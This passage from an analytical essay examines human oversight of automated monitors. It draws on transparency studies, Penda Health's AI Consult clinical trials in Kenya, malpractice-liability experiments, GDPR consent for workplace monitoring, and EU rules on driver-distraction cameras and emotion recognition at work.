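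Other studies of disclosing uncertainty have had mixed results. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that disclosure seemed to improve performance but make an interface less usable. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that disclosure did not increase trust further.

The benefits of transparency may also depend heavily on the task and the display. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that tested transparency in autonomous collision avoidance, found effects on situation awareness and performance but not on mental workload. Designers can therefore reasonably expect some benefit from a well-designed explanation,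 but not from just adding information to a screen.

### Showing pilots an estimate of their own workload

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a display that came closer to showing users the system's model of them. Twenty-four US Army pilots worked on four simulated cockpit tasks at once. In half the sessions, a panel showed their estimated workload, a forecast for the next few seconds, and the thresholds at which the system would suggest or impose a change in who did a task. The estimates came from a model of how the tasks compete for attention, not from measurements of the pilot.

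Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend hiding it by default during demanding flight. Their averages don't clearly support this conclusion. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and responses to warning lights, differed significantly, and both averages were better with the panel. The researchers had reversed these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, which may have led them to misinterpret the results.

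They also write that pilots anticipated events better without the panel, but the averages again show the opposite, at 0.63 with it and about 0.29 without it on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilots understood the current situation slightly less well with the panel (0.70) than without it (0.78). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that disclosure overloads people, and it may even show some benefits.

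The evidence about announcing a change before it happens is clearer. In some sessions the system suggested handing over a task and the pilot decided, while in others the system made the change itself. Pilots' average score for understanding the situation was 0.84 when they decided and 0.64 when the system did. One of the questions asked which tasks had been automated, and a pilot who made the change is unlikely to have missed it.

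### Staying active while a person intervenes

A user who stops a machine also needs to know what it will do next. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes that people should be able to change an AI's behaviour temporarily without shutting it down. The idea builds on a 2017 article by Schmidt and Herrmann.

Some truck drivers switch off automatic braking because cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close and trigger it unnecessarily. They occasionally forget to switch it back on, and may drive for hours without protection they think they have. Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the system for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is back on.

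The AI would stay active in the background during the pause. It could record what the driver does, explain the action they interrupted, and warn them about any protection they have lost. Designers could also use the record to find flaws in the system. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, for example, the designers should change the braking rule.

For the drone operator, pressing the green button would keep drone 2 under their control for perhaps ten minutes, while the monitor continued to check their eyes and showed how much time was left. Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require, and a simple pause requires the least, so it suits someone who may be tired.

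Herrmann allows designers to let the AI end an operator's intervention if it could become dangerous. The operator's power to overrule the AI would then be provisional, and they would need to know this before relying on it. Even a planned return to automatic control could cause mode confusion if the operator had forgotten about it. Herrmann therefore requires the interface to show the operator and anyone else affected by an intervention when it begins and ends, and who is in control.

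So far this is a design proposal with little evidence behind it. Herrmann found individual features that work this way, such as the "party" button on a heating system, but no complete interface to test. Experiments are also difficult because people intervene mainly in exceptional situations, which researchers can't easily reproduce.

### The costs of telling people more

The drone operator's message has 55 words and would take most people about 15 seconds to read, which is half the time the operator has to respond. Woods and Sarter point out that people need to process more information as a situation gets worse, so a demanding display takes up the most attention when users can least spare it. A better message might be "Possible drowsiness. Drone 2 hovers in 30 seconds. Green button cancels." The operator could learn the rest in training or call it up when they have time.

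Disclosing a rule also lets people game it. Herrmann describes a driver who stands between a self-parking car and a tree so that the car will detect an obstacle and turn sooner. That is harmless enough, but a driver who knew that a drowsiness monitor checked for small steering corrections could wiggle the wheel to prevent an alert. A ground proximity warning is much harder to game because it measures the danger itself, so a pilot who climbs to silence it also moves away from the ground.

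People have more reason to game a monitor that reports to their employer than one that only warns them, so an employer might want to keep the exact threshold secret. But if the monitor can take over, users need to know roughly when it will so they can prepare. It would be better to combine several signals, so that faking one isn't enough, and to tell users what those signals are.

Showing people a wrong judgement about their condition might also make them doubt themselves. An alert operator who reads that they seem drowsy could give up control of a drone they were flying well. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often deferred to wrong suggestions about mammograms, but people may defer less readily about their own condition, because they have evidence that the machine lacks. The transparency experiments described here didn't measure self-doubt.

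The closest evidence comes from *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025). In that study, when people misplaced their trust in the software's advice, it told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. Pointing out a user's failing may therefore not help, even when the monitor has judged it correctly.

False reassurance could be more dangerous than false criticism. Tired people tend to underestimate how impaired they are, and a display that reads "alert" would give a drowsy operator another reason to carry on. A monitor could avoid this by reporting signs of drowsiness but never reporting that someone is fit to continue. The operator could still be reassured by the absence of a warning, so they also need to know how often the monitor misses someone who is falling asleep.

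## Whether people can and do overrule the monitor

Clinicians who use AI Consult may reject any of its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and found that clinicians had fully followed fewer than a fifth, and that most of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. In other experiments, medical professionals made the opposite mistake and accepted bad advice they were free to reject.

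Penda Health runs AI Consult in its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a year of supervised practice. One clinical officer says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### How AI Consult works

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians who felt confident about a case sometimes didn't ask. That is a problem for a safety check, because confident clinicians can be wrong. Since January 2025, a new version has checked visits without waiting for a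 request.

The check runs each time the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another field. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

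- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Penda added the tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was on its way.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it alone.

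Penda first ran the checks only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Moving the checks earlier let clinicians change their minds in private. This didn't help clinicians who wrote up their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

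### Fewer errors, after some persuasion

Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from the two groups. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a one-month run-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the other group.

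OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised on the tool's development, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). The raters did not know which group each record came from, which gives some protection against bias. A bigger weakness is that they judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance.

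At the start, clinicians often did nothing about red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable in the meantime, so these improvements can't be attributed entirely to coaching and ranking.

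Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw them probably learned both better medicine and what their notes had to contain to pass GPT-4o's check, since the physicians' ratings improved as well. The change also lasted longer than baseball umpires' adjustments after a reversed call, which researchers could no longer detect by the next game.

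### Did patients do better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the same version in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

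In these raw figures, treatment failed slightly less often without AI. But after the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't.

The two results can point in opposite directions if more of the AI patients attended clinics where treatment often fails. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

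| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with harder cases | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with easier cases | 2 of 200 (1%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse in the total because most of its patients are at the clinic with harder cases. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients with AI and 24 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. The estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.

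The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which were already rare. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

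### A thousand red alerts

The trial's expert panel, six Kenyan family physicians, also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

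That last figure is a share of all 1,000 decisions, not just the refusals. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from people who had followed the advice at least in part. Clinicians probably often took some of the advice but left out something important. The panel rated only 82 alerts as less than safe and appropriate, so at least 150 of the 232 rejected alerts contained advice the panel approved of.

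The clinicians clearly could reject the monitor's advice. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make them follow it, and they could leave a decision unchanged after acknowledging the pop-up. But the number of unresolved alerts probably overstates how often they overruled the monitor. Korom and colleagues point out that an alert can go unresolved because the clinician didn't see it or didn't read it, as well as because they chose not to act on it.

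Some of the refusals may also have been more justified than they looked. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary, and a clinician may know something that isn't in the notes, such as that the patient can't afford a test. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But such reasons probably don't explain most of the 716 decisions, so the best interpretation is that clinicians had real authority to overrule the tool and often used it badly.

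GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, so a newer version of the tool would probably give better advice. Refusals would then do more harm, unless clinicians noticed the improvement and refused less often.

### Giving way to wrong advice

There is also some evidence from the same clinics that clinicians fail to overrule bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from the earlier version, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 cases, and clinicians at least partly adopted it in 67 of them, or 58%. They acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the potentially harmful advice.

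Clinicians' tendency to stick to their first plan could explain at least part of the gap. In 62% of the visits, they changed nothing in response to the AI. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most of the AI's faults were omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow an endorsement by doing nothing but has to do extra work to follow a correction. Clinicians who mostly kept their first plan would therefore appear to accept bad advice and reject good advice, even if they didn't prefer bad advice.

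By contrast, wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. The results may differ from Kenya's partly because the radiologists saw a suggestion before they had committed themselves, while Penda's clinicians had already written something down. Committing first probably protects people from wrong advice, but it also makes right advice easier to ignore.

Other research suggests that the people who gain most from advice are also the most vulnerable to its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), diagnoses suggested by language models helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate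 than they were without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

Overruling can do more harm than good even when a person is fairly good at spotting bad advice. Suppose that 92 of every 100 pieces of advice are right, and that a clinician rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The clinician avoids 6.4 mistakes and makes 18.4 new ones, so they would have done better to follow everything. In general, if a is the share of advice that is right, overruling reduces the number of mistakes only if

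(1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected) > a × (share of right advice rejected).

In this example, the clinician would have to reject fewer than 7% of the right suggestions. The calculation overstates the harm of rejecting right suggestions because it assumes that doing so always leads to a mistake, when the clinician's own plan may also be sound. It also counts all mistakes equally, though one dangerous recommendation could outweigh many unnecessary refusals. But it supports the view that, as machines improve, the fact that they sometimes err is not enough to justify giving a human the final say.

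### Who gets the blame

A clinician who is willing to disagree with an AI may still worry about a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

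Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who knows that an AI has flagged a scan has a reason to look harder. That reason is weaker when the AI raises many false alarms, because radiologists then have to overrule it routinely. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

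Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They repeated an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. A cancer patient comes to harm after a doctor gives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, with or against the AI's advice. The 1,202 Americans in the study rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

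| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI supported it, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points more reasonable when the dose was standard. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give standard care therefore gets neither increase. When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the two effects nearly cancel, and participants judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. The 248 German physicians also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03).

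These ratings are of short written stories, not jury verdicts reached after expert testimony, and every story begins with a harmed patient. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be right rarely has to defend the decision in court, so courts mostly hear cases in which disagreement went badly. That gives doctors a reason to go along with a monitor even when they think it is probably wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

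The same article describes a possible remedy, which is for radiologists to read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% thought a radiologist had failed in their duty after reading a scan once, with the flag already in view. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it twice. A first reading without the AI helps preserve independent judgement, though it takes longer. But the radiologist missed the bleed in both scenarios, so the patient was no better off. Hospitals could adopt the extra reading as a legal precaution without radiologists putting much thought into it.

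Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the law should put more responsibility on the organisation that deploys an AI. Social workers, for example, can be blamed for ignoring an algorithm if they override it and a tragedy follows, but also for enforcing its bias if they follow it. Under Htin's proposal, an employer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of an AI without giving them the means to oversee it.

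### Testing for a real power to overrule

Whether a person has those means depends on time, information, skill and freedom from penalty, and an organisation can test for each.

A clinician needs enough time to read an alert, check it against the patient and change the plan. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and most of the extra time came in visits with many checks. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic could compare how clinicians respond to similar alerts in busy and quiet hours. If they dismiss or accept far more alerts in busy hours, they probably don't have time to judge them.

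Clinicians also need to know why the alert appeared and how often such alerts are wrong, and they need some evidence of their own. AI Consult shows a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but no error rate. Clinicians do have their own evidence, because they have examined the patient and the model has only the notes. To test whether they are using it, a clinic could ask them for a one-line reason in a sample of cases where they rejected the advice, before anyone knows how the patient fared. A good reason would identify a fault in the advice or a fact the model didn't have.

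Skill at catching bad advice is harder to observe in ordinary work because bad advice is uncommon. Only about one in 24 of the reviewed red alerts was unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians get little practice at catching them. A clinic could mix wrong alerts with right ones in a simulation and measure how many of each the clinician rejects. It would need both numbers because a clinician who rejected every alert would catch all the wrong ones. Htin recommends similar training for failures and notes that American rail regulators already require training on the limits of automated train control.

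An organisation can test whether people are free to overrule the monitor without penalty by comparing how it treats two people who made the same mistake, one by following the monitor and the other by overruling it. If it treats the second person worse, it is punishing disagreement as well as error. The mock jurors in the brain-bleed case punished disagreement in this way, at least when they didn't know the AI's error rate.

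Penda's ranking was a much milder pressure, but it counted every unresolved red alert against the clinician, whether or not the refusal was sound. Physicians found a significant treatment error in 68% of visits where the last check of the treatment was red, compared with 34% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so an unresolved alert was no sign of a mistake. (These figures include visits in which the clinician couldn't see the alerts.)

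Dropping the ranking might harm patients, since care improved more after Penda introduced it along with the coaching. Penda could instead have a senior colleague review a sample of each clinician's unresolved alerts and base the ranking on those the clinician had no good reason to leave unresolved. That would take up senior staff's time, but clinicians could then reject a bad alert without lowering their rank.

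## Consent to monitoring and who receives the record

Penda's clinicians could reject an alert, but they had no say in whether the clinic counted their rejections. Many employees are in a similar position. Suppose a haulage company puts a camera in each truck to watch the driver's eyes and warn of drowsiness. It asks every driver to sign a consent form and fires any who refuse.

### Four conditions for valid consent

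The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be informed, specific and freely given, and lets people withdraw it at any time. The threat of dismissal affects each of these conditions differently.

To give informed consent, the driver needs to know what the camera detects, how often it is wrong and who will see its warnings. The company can explain all this and still threaten to fire drivers who refuse monitoring, but a driver who can't afford to lose the job has little reason to read the explanation.

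Specific consent covers a stated purpose. A driver who signs one form covering drowsiness warnings, performance reviews and sharing data with an insurer makes three decisions with one signature. Separate boxes for each purpose wouldn't help if the driver would lose the job for leaving any of them blank.

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without serious harm, so the company's form clearly fails this condition.

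The driver can't easily revoke consent either. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but this driver would have to resign to withdraw it. Even then, the driver may be able to have a record deleted, but a manager who has read it will still remember it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse their employer, and that consent therefore can't be the legal basis for most uses of their data at work. The Board allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

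By this standard, the haulage company could ask for consent if drivers who declined the camera kept the same routes and pay, perhaps with an extra rest break in place of the camera. Some drivers might still suspect that refusing would hurt their chances of promotion.

Under the Board's position, the driver can still take the job and the company may still be able to install the camera. This is a reply to the objection that it is patronising to tell an adult they can't trade some privacy for a job, when people accept unpleasant working conditions for a wage all the time. The company just can't use the driver's signature as its justification and needs another legal basis, often that the monitoring is necessary for a legitimate interest that the driver's interests don't outweigh. This probably protects drivers better, because a signature is easy to get from someone who needs the job, while the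 company would have to explain why a less intrusive measure wouldn't work.

### Three grounds for monitoring

Monitoring can be justified by the user's own choice, an employer's demand or the protection of other people:

| Ground | What needs to be true | Whether the user can end it | Who needs a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | The user understands the monitor and could do without it | Yes, unless they chose otherwise in advance | Only the user, if anyone |
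| An employer's demand | The work requires it and a milder measure wouldn't do | Often only by changing jobs | Perhaps a manager, for a stated purpose |
| Protection of others | The user could harm people who haven't accepted the risk, and monitoring reduces it | Not necessarily while others are in danger | Often nobody |

All three grounds could support a drowsiness warning in the truck's cab. The driver wants to get home, the company wants to avoid a crash, and other road users want the driver to be awake. But they don't equally support keeping a record, because a pedestrian is safe once the drowsy driver stops, whether or not anyone records it.

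The best safety argument for keeping a record is that some drivers might ignore warnings night after night. A company could address this by keeping a record only when a driver repeatedly fails to respond, which would leave most drivers with no record.

### Monitors that people choose for themselves

*WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartwatch system that lets users choose which small habits it detects, such as nail-biting, lip-picking or leg-shaking. The user performs the habit several times for ten seconds each, with short breaks in between. Software that already recognises general human movement learns the new habit from these examples, and the watch then alerts the user when it detects the habit.

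In tests with 26 people, the system's average accuracy was 76.8% with three examples and 87.7% with ten. In a later four-hour study, 21 people used the system, which reduced the unwanted actions by 64% on average and outperformed a simpler, rule-based system by 29%.

This is good evidence that a monitor can work when the user, rather than the manufacturer, chooses its target. It is weaker evidence about lasting change, because four hours is a short time to break a habit. The study also had no comparison group whose target was imposed on them, so it can't show how much choosing the target helped.

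Participants sometimes misjudged how strong and effective the alerts were, so even people who choose their own monitor may need to see how it is performing before deciding whether to keep it.

### Binding a later self

A person can also choose a monitor now and make it hard to cancel later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In what psychiatrists call a "Ulysses contract", after his Latin name, patients decide while well how others should treat them during a future crisis, even if they object at the time.

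The argument for honouring such an arrangement is that the earlier decision may better reflect what the person wants. It is most convincing when the person was in a better state to decide at the time, foresaw that they would want to cancel, and agreed to be bound only for a short time. The argument against is that the person may have learned something new since then. For example, a driver might tell the car in the afternoon to stop if it detects drowsiness, then have to take an injured passenger to hospital at midnight.

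The car should usually let a driver cancel the stop after a drowsiness warning, because a driver who can respond to a prompt is probably alert. In the earlier example, 585 drivers received a warning, but only 15.4% of them were drowsy. Since 20% of drowsy drivers and 95% of alert ones answered a prompt, 18 drowsy drivers and about 470 alert ones would answer. A driver who answered would therefore have about a 3.7% chance of being drowsy, far below the 20% threshold for pulling over.

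That reasoning fails if the driver cancels several warnings in an hour, because a drowsy person can stay awake long enough to press a button. The driver could plan for this too by deciding in the afternoon that the car should accept one cancellation and then stop.

Alcohol is a harder case because a drunk driver can still press a cancel button. A driver who worries about drinking could have an alcohol interlock fitted, which stops the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol on their breath. It would make little sense to let the driver cancel the lock outside a bar. A request to remove it could instead take effect the next day, giving the driver time to sober up and reconsider. The driver would still need another way to get home or call for help.

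Consent law complicates arrangements in which drivers bind themselves in advance to monitoring. If a company processes a driver's data on the basis of consent, the driver can withdraw that consent at any time. The company could avoid much of this problem by designing a device that keeps the data in the car, under the driver's control. An advance agreement also gives no authority to an employer who writes the terms. A driver who agrees to every future camera because they need the job hasn't made a free choice.

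### The camera in new European cars

The EU now requires driver monitoring, and one of the main reasons is to protect other people. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), all new cars and vans have needed a distraction warning system since 7 July 2026. The underlying law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), also applies to new buses and trucks, and had covered newly approved models since July 2024.

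Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the system must detect when the driver's gaze stays too long in a zone that starts 30 degrees below eye level. The zone includes the driver's lap and, in many cars, the lower controls. By default, it excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, the roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead.

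At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking into this zone. A car at 50 km/h travels about 49 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Both limits can be 1.5 seconds longer when conditions make the driver's gaze harder to measure. A brief glance away from the zone doesn't restart the count.

The warning must be visual and include a sound, a vibration or both, and it may get stronger until the driver looks up. The rule doesn't require the car to brake or steer. The system must also alert the driver if it has failed and describe the conditions in which it may not work.

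Drivers can switch off either the warnings or the whole system, depending on what the manufacturer offers. Whatever they switch off comes back on the next time they start the car, so they can refuse it for a journey but not permanently. The system may also switch itself off when the car is driving itself and another system is monitoring the driver.

Under the 2019 regulation, the distraction and drowsiness monitors may not continuously record or keep data beyond what they need for their purpose. They must keep the data inside a closed system and delete it immediately after processing, and third parties may not have access to it "at any time". The technical rules allow the distraction monitor to use an image of the driver's face to work out where the driver is looking, but forbid it from identifying the driver.

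An employer who owns a truck should get nothing from these systems, even though it might argue that it isn't a third party, because the data should already have been deleted. But fleet operators can buy additional monitoring. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems, advertises a service "beyond GSR compliance" (GSR is the General Safety Regulation, the 2019 law) that adds human intervention to the warnings. The regulation's special limits apply to the systems it requires, so drivers under such a service would probably have to rely on general data protection and employment law.

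### Beeping and surveillance

*Was die neue Kamera-Pflicht im Auto für uns bedeutet*, a report from the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, describes many cars as extremely sensitive to drivers looking away from the road. They can beep constantly when a driver briefly looks at the scenery, searches for a song on the touchscreen or glances at children in the back. Some testers found this exhausting.

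The legal minimum doesn't explain all of these complaints, because scenery outside the window isn't in the zone and children in the back seats are usually too far behind the driver to be in it. Manufacturers may add their own warnings, so the needless beeping probably comes from stricter settings or measurement errors. Manufacturers could fix much of it without a change in the law.

The European Transport Safety Council raised the opposite concern in *Mandatory distraction warning systems won't detect most important types of distraction* (2023). It warned that a draft of the rule would catch long looks at the driver's lap or feet but miss drivers looking at touchscreens or dashboard-mounted phones, or turning round to attend to children. The final rule includes touchscreens in its tests when they are low enough to fall in the zone. Looks at a phone mounted just below the windscreen could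 still escape detection, so a system that annoys careful drivers could also fail to warn dangerous ones.

Authorities' spot checks can also use a single test driver who, by default, has no glasses, hat or beard. Such a test can't show how well the system works for other drivers, and gaze estimates can be less accurate for some groups.

False alarms may also lead drivers to switch the system off at the start of every journey. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a survey in which only 35% of drivers were "very satisfied" with driver aids in general, and says that false alarms reduce acceptance.

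The other complaint is about surveillance. Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues in the American libertarian magazine Reason that the rule turns private cars into "efficient surveillance systems" and that it's unclear how anyone will enforce the limits on data. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026) reports that German data protection officials see no general breach of privacy law. A spokesman for the federal data protection commissioner told dpa that the ban on sharing data and the duty to delete it meet data protection requirements.

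The spokesman also partly answered the question about enforcement. Germany's state data protection authorities can check compliance, and the federal motor authority can test vehicles and order recalls. But drivers can't see whether their car deletes the data, so they depend on officials to check. If the authorities carry out these checks, the danger of domination is much smaller than with a log that managers may open at will.

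The safety benefit is plausible but unproven. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told dpa that field studies show such systems can improve where drivers look, but that researchers have not yet shown that they reduce crashes in real traffic. According to ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads*, the Commission estimates that the EU's whole vehicle safety package could save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. That estimate also covers automatic braking and many other measures, so it is little evidence of what cameras contribute.

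Given this uncertainty, the EU's approach seems reasonable. It imposes a camera on people who may not want one, but the system keeps no lasting record and they can turn it off. A more forceful intervention would need better evidence. In the United States, a 2021 law calls for systems that detect impaired drivers and "prevent or limit" driving, though regulators have missed their 2024 deadline for the detailed rules. Brown expects that drivers won't be able to switch these systems off. If so, a false alarm could leave a sober person stranded.

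### Emotion and fatigue at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent, so an employee's agreement doesn't make it lawful to use software that infers anger or sadness from their face.

The Act's explanatory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion, and gives the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer that monitors only drowsiness therefore doesn't need the safety exception, because the ban doesn't apply. It still has to comply with data protection law.

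The boundary could be hard to enforce. Drooping eyelids might be a sign of drowsiness or boredom. The ban would not cover a camera that labels them "drowsy" but would probably cover one that labels them "bored", even if both used the same measurements.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly. It covers protecting life and health, not property, and it doesn't allow general monitoring of employees for stress or burnout, even if the employer calls it a wellbeing programme. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythms, so software that infers distress from the words of an employee's message would fall outside it.

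The Platform Work Directive closes that gap for some workers. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, including many who are legally self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source of the data. Platforms also may not use these systems to process private conversations or to collect data when the person isn't working or offering to work.

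Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no general safety exception to its ban on emotional data. A platform couldn't defend an automated stress score by arguing that stressed riders have more accidents. It is less clear whether tiredness counts as a psychological state under the directive, so a fatigue monitor might be easier to defend, especially if it measured only physical signs.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it lets workers ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms must give the staff who oversee the system the authority to override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This kind of protection makes a right to overrule usable, although here it covers the overseers rather than the workers the system monitors.

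### One warning, four recipients

Suppose a truck driver gets a drowsiness warning at 3:50 a.m. from the invented monitor described earlier, whose warnings are right 15.4% of the time. The monitor is part of a fleet system that can keep records. The warning means something different to each person who might receive it.

If only the driver receives the record, they can compare it with how they feel, open a window or stop for coffee. A false alarm distracts them only briefly, and nobody will ask them to justify continuing to drive.

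A manager can fix problems that a driver can't, for example by changing the night schedule if ten drivers get warnings between three and five in the morning. But if the manager uses warnings in performance reviews, drivers have a reason to trick the monitor or cover the camera. The company could get most of the benefit by giving the manager totals for each shift, without drivers' names. In a small company, the totals might still reveal who was driving, so the company would also need a rule against using them for discipline.

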